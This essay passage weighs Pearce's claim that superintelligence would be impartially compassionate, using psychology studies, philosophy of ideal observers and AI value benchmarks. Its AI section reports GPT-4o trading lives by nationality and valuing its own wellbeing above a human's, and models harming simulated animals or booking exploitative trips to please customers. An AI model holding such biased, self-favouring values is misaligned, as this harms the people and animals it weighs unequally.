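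Mayer, Jusyte and colleagues (2018), in *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, also measured what people did. They showed short videos to 42 violent offenders and 33 other men. Half the videos showed people suffering, and half showed people doing everyday things. After each video, the viewer divided ten units of money between himself and the person in it, knowing he would be paid for what he kept. Each man also divided the money once with an imaginary partner, without watching a video. The table shows the average number of units they gave away.

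| | Violent offenders | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 4.12 | 5.27 |
| Video of everyday activity | 2.16 | 3.28 |
| Video of suffering | 6.83 | 8.08 |

The offenders gave three times as much to people they had seen suffering as to people they had seen going about their day. Mayer and colleagues interpret this as the offenders helping because they felt for those who suffered. That is plausible, but the videos also showed who needed help. Both groups gave less to someone who seemed fine than to a partner they knew nothing about. A loss of empathy would be an odd explanation for this, and they may have thought that people who seemed fine didn't need the money.

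In the study, men who described themselves as more psychopathic gave less after the videos, with a correlation of −0.38. They were no worse at judging what the guests in a film of a dinner party were thinking and feeling. The offenders with higher psychopathy scores did, however, report weaker feelings when they watched people suffer. This fits Pearce's view that feeling moves people and that knowing about others from the outside is not enough. But the men may have felt less because they cared less to begin with.

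### Pain that patients don't mind

The cases so far concern other people's pain. The motivation claim would be harder to defend if people could be indifferent to their own pain, like David Lewis's imaginary madman. Patients with pain asymbolia seem to be indifferent in this way. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six people who developed the condition after a stroke or head injury. They had no basic loss of sensation, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli, showed little or no distress, and didn't react to threatening gestures.

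Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001) that pain normally has several components and that these patients have lost the unpleasant one. On this reading, Pearce would expect their indifference, because what they feel lacks the hedonic tone that, in his view, motivates people.

Colin Klein gave a different explanation in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015). He thought a change in pain alone couldn't explain why the patients also ignored threats. He argued that their pains are normal, but that they no longer care about their bodies in the way that makes pain matter to people. If he is right, pain moves us only because we already care about the body that is in pain, and a superintelligence without that concern could represent everyone's pain correctly and still do nothing about it.

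Klein's explanation has the advantage of also accounting for how patients react to threats. However, a patient who no longer responds emotionally to danger may have lost the unpleasantness of fear along with the unpleasantness of pain, which would fit Grahek's account. The patients can say that they are in pain, but they can't compare it side by side with ordinary pain to check whether anything is missing. Pearce's claim is about agony, and asymbolia doesn't provide a clear case of agony without the wish for it to end, because these patients don't report pain that feels terrible but that they are happy to leave as it is.

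Pleasure and motivation are more clearly separate. In the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, but they licked their lips as much as before when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Berridge concluded that the brain has one system for liking things and another for wanting them. He may be right, although licking their lips doesn't prove that the rats felt pleasure.

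Richard Lamb and his colleagues (1991) let former heroin addicts earn injections by pressing a lever thousands of times. The volunteers worked for a very low dose of morphine even though it felt no different to them from a placebo, but they stopped working for the placebo. Perhaps the dose gave them pleasure too faint to report. If it didn't, something other than hedonic tone motivated them.

This bears on Pearce's guess that no mind could be drawn to paperclips independently of pleasure and pain. He can reply that the morphine motivated the volunteers without mattering to them, because nothing matters without hedonic tone. But if a machine can want paperclips in the way the volunteers wanted morphine, it will make them whether or not they matter to it in that sense.

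### Jumping the queue for one child

Even if feeling for others reliably led to helping them, the impartiality claim would need the help to go to whoever needed it most. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson and his colleagues tested whether empathy directs help this way. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness, who was on the waiting list of a charity that tried to improve such children's last years. The researchers told half of them to stay objective and the other half to imagine how she felt. All participants could then move her ahead of children who had waited longer, needed help more or had less time to live.

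| Instruction | Moved Sheri up | Left her in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stay objective | 10 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| Imagine her feelings | 22 (73%) | 8 (27%) |

The participants didn't know that Sheri was fictional. Those who had imagined her feelings were more than twice as likely to move her ahead of children who had a better claim. In a related experiment in the same paper, people whose feelings for someone led them to favour that person agreed that this was less fair than treating everyone alike.

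Pearce can fairly reply that the participants imagined only one child's feelings, which is the kind of limited access he blames for partiality. If they had shared the feelings of every child on the list, Sheri might have had no advantage. The experiment shows that empathizing with only one person can make people less fair than empathizing with no one, but it didn't test what happens when people empathize with everyone involved.

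Other research suggests that human sympathy doesn't add up across people as this reply requires. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) asked people in Israel to contribute towards treatment for sick children. When the appeal identified the children, people offered more for a single child than for a group of eight who needed the same total sum, so the greater suffering moved them less. A mind without human limits on attention might not have this weakness, but then it would need a way to add up the children's suffering besides being moved by each of them.

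### Ethicists, students and meat

An argument might lead someone to be impartial without any unusual feeling. Ethics professors are a natural group to study because they know the arguments about Jane's hamburger better than almost anyone. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects at universities in five American states.

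| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals' meat is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat the evening before. The difference in what they ate could have been due to chance.

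If the ethicists are right about meat, this is evidence against the idea that knowing a moral truth compels people to act on it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because many people who think a practice is bad don't think it is very bad, and someone who objects to eating meat "regularly" can consistently eat it occasionally. Schwitzgebel and Rust also couldn't tell what the ethicists would have eaten if they had gone into another field.

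In an experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

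The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The argument, or something else about the class, changed what people ate. A fall of seven percentage points is impressive for a single class, but most of the students who had been buying meat evidently kept buying it.

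The same three philosophers followed this up in 2021 with 730 students, all of whom read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism. Half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The film had no detectable effect on the students' opinions or on how many pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, though it should have made a clear difference if vivid representation of suffering is what moves people. Meat purchases may have fallen more among those who saw the film, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students. Pearce can fairly say that watching a pig on a screen is nothing like having the pig's experiences.

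If Pearce's thesis is right, people should also become more impartial as they grow more intelligent. Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber (2019) developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism, the practice of giving beings less moral weight because of their species. They found that people who scored higher on it also tended to be more racist and sexist. That fits his view that these biases have a common source, but it doesn't show whether greater intelligence would remove them. A correlation between speciesism and cognitive ability would have to be large to support his thesis. A correlation of −0.2, for example, would mean that differences in ability accounted for only 4% of the variance in speciesism.

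Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, both adults and children aged five to nine, whom to save in dilemmas that set humans against dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one person, whereas almost all the adults would save one person over a hundred pigs. The adults gave the animals far less weight even though adults know more than children and reason better.

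The adults may have been right. If a human being has much more to lose than a pig, an impartial agent would often save the human too. But it's very unlikely that most adults had worked out that the ratio was over a hundred to one. They had probably learned from other adults that humans come first, and greater intelligence hadn't led them to question it.

### Two girls with a connected brain

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with their heads joined, may come closest to having direct access to another mind. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses to the rest of the brain. Their family and doctors have reported that one girl can sometimes name what the other is looking at while her own eyes are covered, and that one can feel it when someone touches the other.

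If these reports are accurate, the twins support the possibility that a person can know another's experience by having something like it, which Pearce's claim about understanding depends on. But they are a single case, and most of what is publicly known about them comes from family, doctors and journalists rather than controlled experiments. They have also spent their whole lives side by side, so each has had unusual opportunities to learn how the other reacts. Even a perfect test of what they can detect wouldn't show whether they share one experience or have two similar ones. Their affection for each other is weak evidence about the effects of shared feeling, since most sisters are fond of each other.

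One story about them fits Pearce's view less well. In a 2011 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, Susan Dominus reported that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't. The family found this out when Krista was eating some and Tatiana, who had none in her mouth, tried to scrape it off her own tongue. Tatiana seems to have tasted the ketchup without sharing Krista's enjoyment. If so, a mind could have very direct access to another's sensations without feeling the same way about them.

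## What tests of AI systems show about impartial concern

Researchers can put the same moral questions to language models that differ far more in ability than people do. Comparing the answers is a rough test of whether values become more impartial as ability grows.

Tests of AI systems can't evaluate Pearce's whole thesis because, in his view, these systems feel nothing and so have never represented anyone's suffering as it feels. But some people hope that intelligence alone will make machines moral, and they would have some support if more capable models weighed everyone's interests more equally. Pearce wouldn't expect this from a machine without feelings, and the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect it either.

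### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured what 23 models prefer by giving them pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a scale of utilities that would reproduce the answers. On this scale each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

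$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If $x$ is one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, it picks $x$ about 84% of the time.

To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people from each group an outcome involved, and fitted a curve for each group $X$:

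$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 for two countries, while $b$ is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. One life from the first country has a utility of 2.3. Ten lives from the second have about the same utility, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3, so the exchange rate is ten to one.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Japanese people live longer than Americans on average, but nowhere near ten times longer, and life expectancy can't explain why the model also ranked Pakistani lives above American ones, since Pakistanis die younger on average.

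Larger models had more consistent preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of preferences were circular. But preferences can be consistent without being impartial, as Jane's are when she orders the hamburger. The study measures consistency across model sizes but illustrates the exchange rates with GPT-4o, so it doesn't establish whether larger models value lives more equally. Larger models' preferences were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, so the similarity may not be evidence of convergence on moral truth.

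### Do the answers survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions, which suggests that each model's broad ranking is stable. But a model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike however the question is phrased, and a few such contrasts can keep the correlation high even if closer comparisons, such as those between nationalities, shift a good deal.

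Other work gives more reason for caution. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines a report that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. With reworded prompts, GPT-4o chose the utilitarian answer to the trolley dilemma 99–100% of the time, just as the reasoning models did. An apparent effect of better reasoning came from the wording. (The trolley dilemma asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, so it is at best an indirect test of impartiality.)

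*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $500 for a kayak and $200 for a tent should want $300 to swap the kayak for the tent. The models' figures broke such rules often enough that no single utility function could summarise them. The models were judging someone else's preferences, but the inconsistency casts doubt on the assumption that a model's numerical answers come from one underlying scale.

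It is also unclear whether the rankings affect what models do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models didn't produce better work for outcomes they ranked higher, though other cues did affect the quality of their output. GPT-4o's ranking of Japanese lives above American ones may therefore not reflect a goal it pursues.

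### Larger models and the greater good

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest results by model size. The researchers gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes. Five of its statements concern impartial beneficence, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do others a great deal of good. Models rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings over six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed.

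The table pairs smaller or earlier models with larger or later ones from the same developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models.

| Developer | Smaller or earlier model | Larger or later model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3 8B: 5.49 | Llama 3 70B: 4.01 |
| 01.AI | Yi 6B: 5.37 | Yi 34B: 4.63 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B: 5.58 | Mixtral 8x7B: 4.21 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: 4.78 | GPT-4: 3.64 |
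| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 4.43 | Claude 3 Opus: 3.13 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 5.82 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 3.15 |

In every pair, the more capable model endorsed impartial beneficence less. This moved the stronger models' scores towards the average for ordinary people, 3.65, and three scored below it, though GPT-4 only by 0.01. The three pairs with known sizes showed the same pattern on 90 new statements.

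Small models may tend to agree with whatever they read, but that can't fully explain the results, because most of them rejected the questionnaire's statements about harming some people to help others. The statements about impartial concern are also demanding, and someone can think that a stranger's pain matters as much as her own and still deny that keeping spare money is wrong. In addition, these models are at least two years old.

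### Pigs, dogs and chimpanzees

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 remarks that take the use of animals for granted, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong.

More capable models did not reliably condemn more of the remarks. Llama 3.3 70B condemned about 53% of them, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B condemned 31%. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21%, and Google's Gemini models condemned fewer with each version. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, condemned 8 percentage points more than the company's ordinary chat model.

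Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models the dilemmas in which adults mostly save one person over a hundred pigs. The models favoured the human even more strongly than adults do. Yet when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities and an equal capacity to suffer, the models had no preference, whereas people chose the human. Five of the seven chose a chimpanzee over a human with lower mental abilities. This suggests that the models' choices depended more on mental ability than on species, though the questions drew attention to ability and may have prompted that answer. Favouring mental ability also isn't quite what Pearce means by impartiality, since he would count how much each individual can feel.

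Models' treatment of different animals is harder to defend. Four models were asked to complete sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, they complied 59% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time. Pigs have at least as strong an interest in staying alive as dogs do, so the models seem to have picked up this distinction from Western eating habits.

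In a related 2025 study, Arturs Kaņepājs and colleagues tested whether models' answers to questions, some from Reddit and some invented, risked harm to animals. A model may do well on such questions because it knows the vocabulary of animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses items from ANIMA, formerly the Animal Harm Benchmark, that guard against this by pairing an answer that favours the animals with one that acknowledges their welfare in similar words but reaches a different conclusion.

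### Will a model pay to spare a pig?

Newer tests examine what models do when kindness requires a sacrifice. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) has nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually uses 2 extra units. Every tractor has more fuel than it needs. All the models avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they could use the controls.

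In one version, the instructions said that the team's score would depend partly on its morality, without defining the word. The other version didn't mention morality. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality scored | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
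| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Capability made some difference when the instructions mentioned morality. The two models that can't reason before answering killed almost everything, and Haiku's kill rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3% when the researchers turned its reasoning off. The trend wasn't smooth, though, as Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than Haiku, killed 17.8%. Without the line about morality, even the model with the lowest kill rate killed every animal it met, and Haiku described a pig in its reasoning as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Reasoning seems to help a model recognize that an instruction about morality applies to pigs, but it doesn't seem to make the model spare them without that instruction.

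All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Having no owner doesn't mean a boar loses less than a pig when it is killed. The results were also fragile. Deleting four lines about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals, cut Sonnet 5's rate from about 18% to 3% and Gemini's from 39% to 4%.

The models' choices may not show how they weigh animals' interests, just as running over pigs in a video game doesn't show how a person weighs the interests of pigs. No animal dies in a simulation, and several models called the task a game in their reasoning. The instructions told the models to act as though the shift were real, but we can't tell how far they did.

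*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as booking agents. Customers made requests, such as for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. An agent that chose at random would avoid animal exploitation 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 scored 19%. The harmful option was always the best match for the request, so these scores partly measure a model's tendency to please the customer.

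When the instructions didn't mention welfare, GPT-5.5 scored lower on consideration for animal welfare than the older GPT-4.1, which scored about 37%. When the instructions said that the travel company valued the welfare of people, animals and places, GPT-5.5's score rose by at least 69 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by only 17.

Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at booking trips and the worst at sparing animals on the farm, so the tests aren't measuring a single trait of concern for animals.

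### What training puts in

Developers usually make models more capable and train them to give particular kinds of answers at the same time. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, show how much training can do by itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes, and it scored 77% on ANIMA. A version trained on questions and answers instead scored 40%, though its training included far less relevant text. The gap between the two versions disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

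The model's score changed this much even though its number of parameters stayed the same. So when one version of Claude condemns fewer remarks than the last, or a large Llama model is less utilitarian than a small one, the cause may be a difference in training.

Some developers say that they shape their models' values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its models to have, including being broadly ethical, and states that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Developers may also increasingly train models to be concerned for animals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats non-human welfare as a systemic risk, according to Brazilek and colleagues. If future models score better on these tests, it may be because companies wanted them to.

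### Sutskever's proposal

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks developers should consider making concern for sentient life an explicit aim. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that this might be easier than building an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He pointed to mirror neurons and to people's empathy for animals. He thinks empathy arises because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, since that is the most efficient way.

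This is close to Pearce's argument, except that Pearce denies a digital AI could be sentient. Even if it could, shared circuits might not be enough to make it impartial. Human brains apparently use shared circuits to some extent, yet people who imagined one sick child's feelings moved her ahead of children who needed help more. An AI that felt most strongly for minds like its own would care about sentient life, but not impartially.

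Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so humans would be a tiny minority of those the system cared about. This seems a poor way to keep people in some control of the future, if that is the goal. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also suggested capping the power of the strongest systems. He mentioned people merging with AI through brain implants as a long-term answer, though he said he didn't like it.

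Patel's worry still applies if Pearce is right that digital minds aren't sentient. An AI that wrongly believed its trillions of copies were sentient would put their supposed interests ahead of ours.

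## Can one mind represent and weigh every experience?

An agent that cared about everyone would still have to decide what to do when helping one creature means hurting another. Pearce expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to decide well because it would know each experience as the creature having it does. To do this, one mind would have to hold the experiences of billions of very different creatures and put them on a common scale. Either task might be impossible, even for a mind without human limits.

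### From the impartial spectator to the ideal observer

Adam Smith's impartial spectator is much more modest than Pearce's. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, people learn to see themselves as others judge them, and then notice that these judges are often ill-informed or have something to gain. So they imagine a well-informed bystander with nothing to gain. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that people can construct this figure from the ordinary experience of judging and being judged. To weigh his interests against a neighbour's, a man looks at both "with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either.

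Ben-Moshe notes that in Smith's account of the impartial spectator, our passions weaken when we see them reflected in other people, which helps to make us impartial. In Smith's best-known example, a man who will lose his little finger tomorrow can't sleep tonight, but he sleeps soundly after hearing that an earthquake has swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified by the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith thinks sympathy is far too weak to explain this, so he credits reason and conscience. Pearce hopes to get the same result by making sympathy enormously stronger.

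There are two ways to put oneself in another's place, and Ben-Moshe finds both in Smith. A farmer who wonders about a pig in a crate can imagine himself in the crate, bored, humiliated and still occupied with his own human worries. Or he can try to imagine being the pig, with a pig's senses and wants. Impartiality between species requires the second, which no human does very well.

Ben-Moshe distinguishes the spectator of a particular society from a universal one. In a slaveholding society, the spectator might count only slaveholders among "all concerned". The universal spectator considers everyone an act affects, because stopping at slaveholders would be arbitrary. Ben-Moshe is writing about people, but his reason seems to apply to pigs too.

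In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth replaced the bystander with something closer to a god. His *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He gave the observer six traits:

- He is omniscient about non-ethical facts. (If he also had to know the ethical facts, the definition would be circular.)
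- He is omnipercipient, which means that he can imagine all these facts at once, as vividly as if he were perceiving them.
- He is disinterested, so he has no stake in any particular person or thing.
- He is dispassionate, so he has no emotions such as jealousy or self-love that are directed at particular individuals.
- He is consistent, and always reacts to the same act in the same way.
- In other respects he is normal.

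Firth's omnipercipience, the ability to imagine anything as vividly as if one perceived it, comes closest to Pearce's idea. Firth saw that knowing a fact isn't always enough, since a minister can know that a bombing raid will kill ten thousand people and feel nothing in particular. But Pearce wants the superintelligence to undergo the experiences themselves, and vivid imagining falls short of that, just as a surgeon can see a patient's burns clearly without feeling them.

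The last trait on the list, being normal, is the one that rules out a paperclip maximiser. A paperclip maximiser could be omniscient, consistent and vividly imaginative. It would even be disinterested in Firth's sense, because it wants paperclips in general rather than particular ones. Firth's observer cares about suffering because he has normal human sympathies, which Firth doesn't try to derive from the observer's knowledge. Michael Campbell (2018) is more open about this in a dissertation on ideal observers, and includes benevolence in the definition.

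Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers with all of Firth's traits could still react differently because they had grown up differently. He had come across a possible case during fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona. Hopi children sometimes kept birds on strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a difference in belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds don't feel pain, but couldn't find one. Michele Moody-Adams later argued that such differences are much harder to rule out than he supposed. But if Brandt was right, learning more facts wouldn't necessarily have led the Hopi to agree with him.

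Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, so if one disapproves of the game with the birds and another doesn't, the game is neither right nor wrong. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that Thomas Carson (1984) developed a version of the theory that allows for disagreement, while Charles Taliaferro (1988) saw no reason to expect any. Pearce would presumably say that nobody who felt the bird's terror could approve of the game. But two observers who felt it might still disagree about how much the children's fun should count against it.

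### Experiences that knowledge shuts out

In the 1990s, several philosophers questioned whether a single mind could represent even one person's possible lives. They were discussing full-information accounts of well-being, which say that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her. Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing one of these critics, calls this fully informed self her "Ideal Advisor". The advisor only has to compare lives that one human might lead. If she can't do that, a single mind is even less likely to be able to compare the lives of humans, pigs and bats.

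David Sobel made the best-known case against the adviser in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, sets out Sobel's argument as a series of options. If the adviser only reads about the lives, she misses what can only be learned through experience, as Mary does in her black-and-white room. So she has to live them, and she can either remember each life when she starts the next or forget it.

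An agent who lives many lives in turn and remembers the earlier ones can't experience the later ones as an ordinary person would. If she remembers forty marriages, for example, she can't fall in love for the first time. Baker's *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* makes the point in a footnote that a fully informed agent can't know what it is like to be surprised.

This is a serious problem for Pearce, because a good deal of suffering depends on ignorance. A dog at the vet's doesn't know that the needle will be out in a second, which is partly why it is so frightened. A superintelligence that knows this can't be frightened in that way. To find out what the dog feels, it would have to stop knowing that the needle will soon be out.

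The order in which the adviser experiences the lives matters too. If she lives the monk's life first, the casino may shock her, and if she lives the gambler's life first, the monastery may bore her. In either order, she does not experience the second life as someone who had led only that life would.

Forgetting solves this problem but creates another. If the adviser loses all memory of each life before the next begins, her memories of one life can't affect how she experiences another, but she also can't compare them. She could give each life a mark as it ends, but the monk and the gambler might both give their own lives top marks, and nobody would remember both lives to judge which was better.

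Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. Nobody can be wholly timid and wholly bold at once, so nobody can fully appreciate both a timid man's dread of a party and a bold man's eagerness for it at the same time. She also denied that a fully informed adviser's wishes would have authority over the person she advises. This is easiest to see with animals, since it isn't obvious why a hen should get whatever an omniscient hen would want. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied to Rosati that a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate viewpoints she no longer holds.

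Don Loeb (1995) worried, more practically, that learning enough would take many lifetimes and that the adviser's verdict might change each time she learned something else. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's deeper point that the limits we remove from the adviser help shape how we value things. For example, people treasure an afternoon with an old friend partly because they won't have many more. A mind with unlimited time might not see why it was special.

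### Would a mind unlike ours do better?

Gwern's main complaint is that these critics treat the ideal adviser as a human being who has been given far more information. A fast enough machine could handle the number of lifetimes, and there is no reason it should go mad from the strain, as Sobel suggested the adviser might. Loeb replied that the laws of psychology don't allow such a mind. Gwern answers that these laws describe only one of the many kinds of mind that physics allows, which seems fair.

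In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel himself later described a way to reduce the effects of order. People who want to know which ice cream they like best can cleanse their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry for each and vary the order. A superintelligence could do better by making copies of itself and giving one copy only the dog's life and another only the pig's, so that memories of one life could not interfere with the other.

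But copying each mind into a larger one recreates the original problem. The world already contains a dog and a pig that each know only their own lives, and putting copies of them into one machine doesn't compare them. Something has to pass from each copy to the part of the larger mind that judges. If the dog's terror itself arrives, what the judging part knows about needles may change that terror. If only a reading arrives, such as "terror, 70 out of 100", the judging part can compare the numbers without feeling anything, much as a nurse compares her patients' temperatures. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern summarises, thought a judge could assess a life perfectly from facts about it, without adopting the viewpoint of the person who lives it. If he was right, the impartial agent needs Pearce's kind of understanding less.

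Pearce could answer that knowledge doesn't always remove feeling. A nervous flyer can know that planes are very safe and still be terrified. Perhaps a superintelligence could hold the dog's terror and its own knowledge of needles in one experience, and compare the terror directly with a pig's. This is a good answer, although the flyer's terror is probably not quite the same as that of someone who thinks the plane is going down.

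The size of the mind poses a harder problem for Pearce. A pig in agony is aware of almost nothing else. In a mind that held ten billion other experiences, the same agony would take up a tiny part of awareness and leave the rest mostly unaffected. If agony is so bad partly because it leaves room for nothing else, then the more experiences a mind holds, the less faithfully it can represent any one agony.

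This kind of understanding also raises a moral problem. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that a machine working out what people want should use abstract models of their possible lives, because detailed ones might amount to creating people. Pearce doesn't think a digital computer could create people by accident. But if understanding pain requires feeling it, as he believes, a superintelligence that understood the pain of a million burned pigs would add that much pain to the world. To choose between ten policies, it would have to feel the suffering that each would cause, including the nine it rejected. An agent that wanted to reduce suffering might do better to feel a few pains once and estimate the rest from brain scans.

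Sobel also worried that an adviser who had known perfect lives might think her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. A superintelligence used to bliss might likewise see no value in a pig's contented afternoon. The same comment suggests that this worry comes from a human quirk, since people judge their situation by what they are used to and feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. A mind that judged experiences on a fixed scale would recognise the pig's afternoon as mildly pleasant.

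Baker himself challenges a different part of the ideal by arguing that no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational. An agent is something that deliberates, but if it already knows from the physics of its own brain that it will let the pig out of its crate, there is no point in deliberating about whether to do so. Baker aims this argument at theories that explain all our reasons for action by what an omniscient agent would choose. Pearce can avoid it by giving up a little omniscience, since his superintelligence could know how every creature feels without knowing what it will decide next.

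Pearce also has one advantage over Firth. Sobel discusses an objection by David Enoch, who points out that it makes sense to clean a watch only if there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, any reading would be as good as any other. Similarly, if an observer's reactions make acts right, it is hard to say why we should prefer a better-informed observer. (Sobel thinks the reason is that we want people's preferences to be about what the options would really be like.) For Pearce, a pig's pain has a certain strength before anyone looks at it, and the superintelligence only measures that strength very accurately. But his view then requires a fact about how the pig's pain compares with a man's.

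### What Harsanyi proved

If the superintelligence has a measure of how well each outcome suits each creature, the obvious way to combine these measures is to add them up. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts three assumptions has to do something very like this:

1. Each individual's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. The observer's preferences meet them too.
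3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

It follows that the observer ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, where $a_i$ is the weight for individual $i$ and $c$ is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

$$W(x)=\sum_i a_i\,u_i(x)+c$$

If the observer also welcomes any change that somebody wants and nobody minds, all the weights are positive.

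The reasoning is short. By the third assumption, two outcomes that give everyone the same utilities are equally good to the observer. So the observer's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities, and we can write it as $f(u)$. Now toss a coin between an outcome with list $u$ and one with list $v$. Each individual's expected utility is the average of its two utilities, and the observer's is the average of $f(u)$ and $f(v)$:

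$$f\!\left(\tfrac12 u+\tfrac12 v\right)=\tfrac12 f(u)+\tfrac12 f(v)$$

The same holds for any other odds. A function that curved anywhere would break this rule, so $f$ has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

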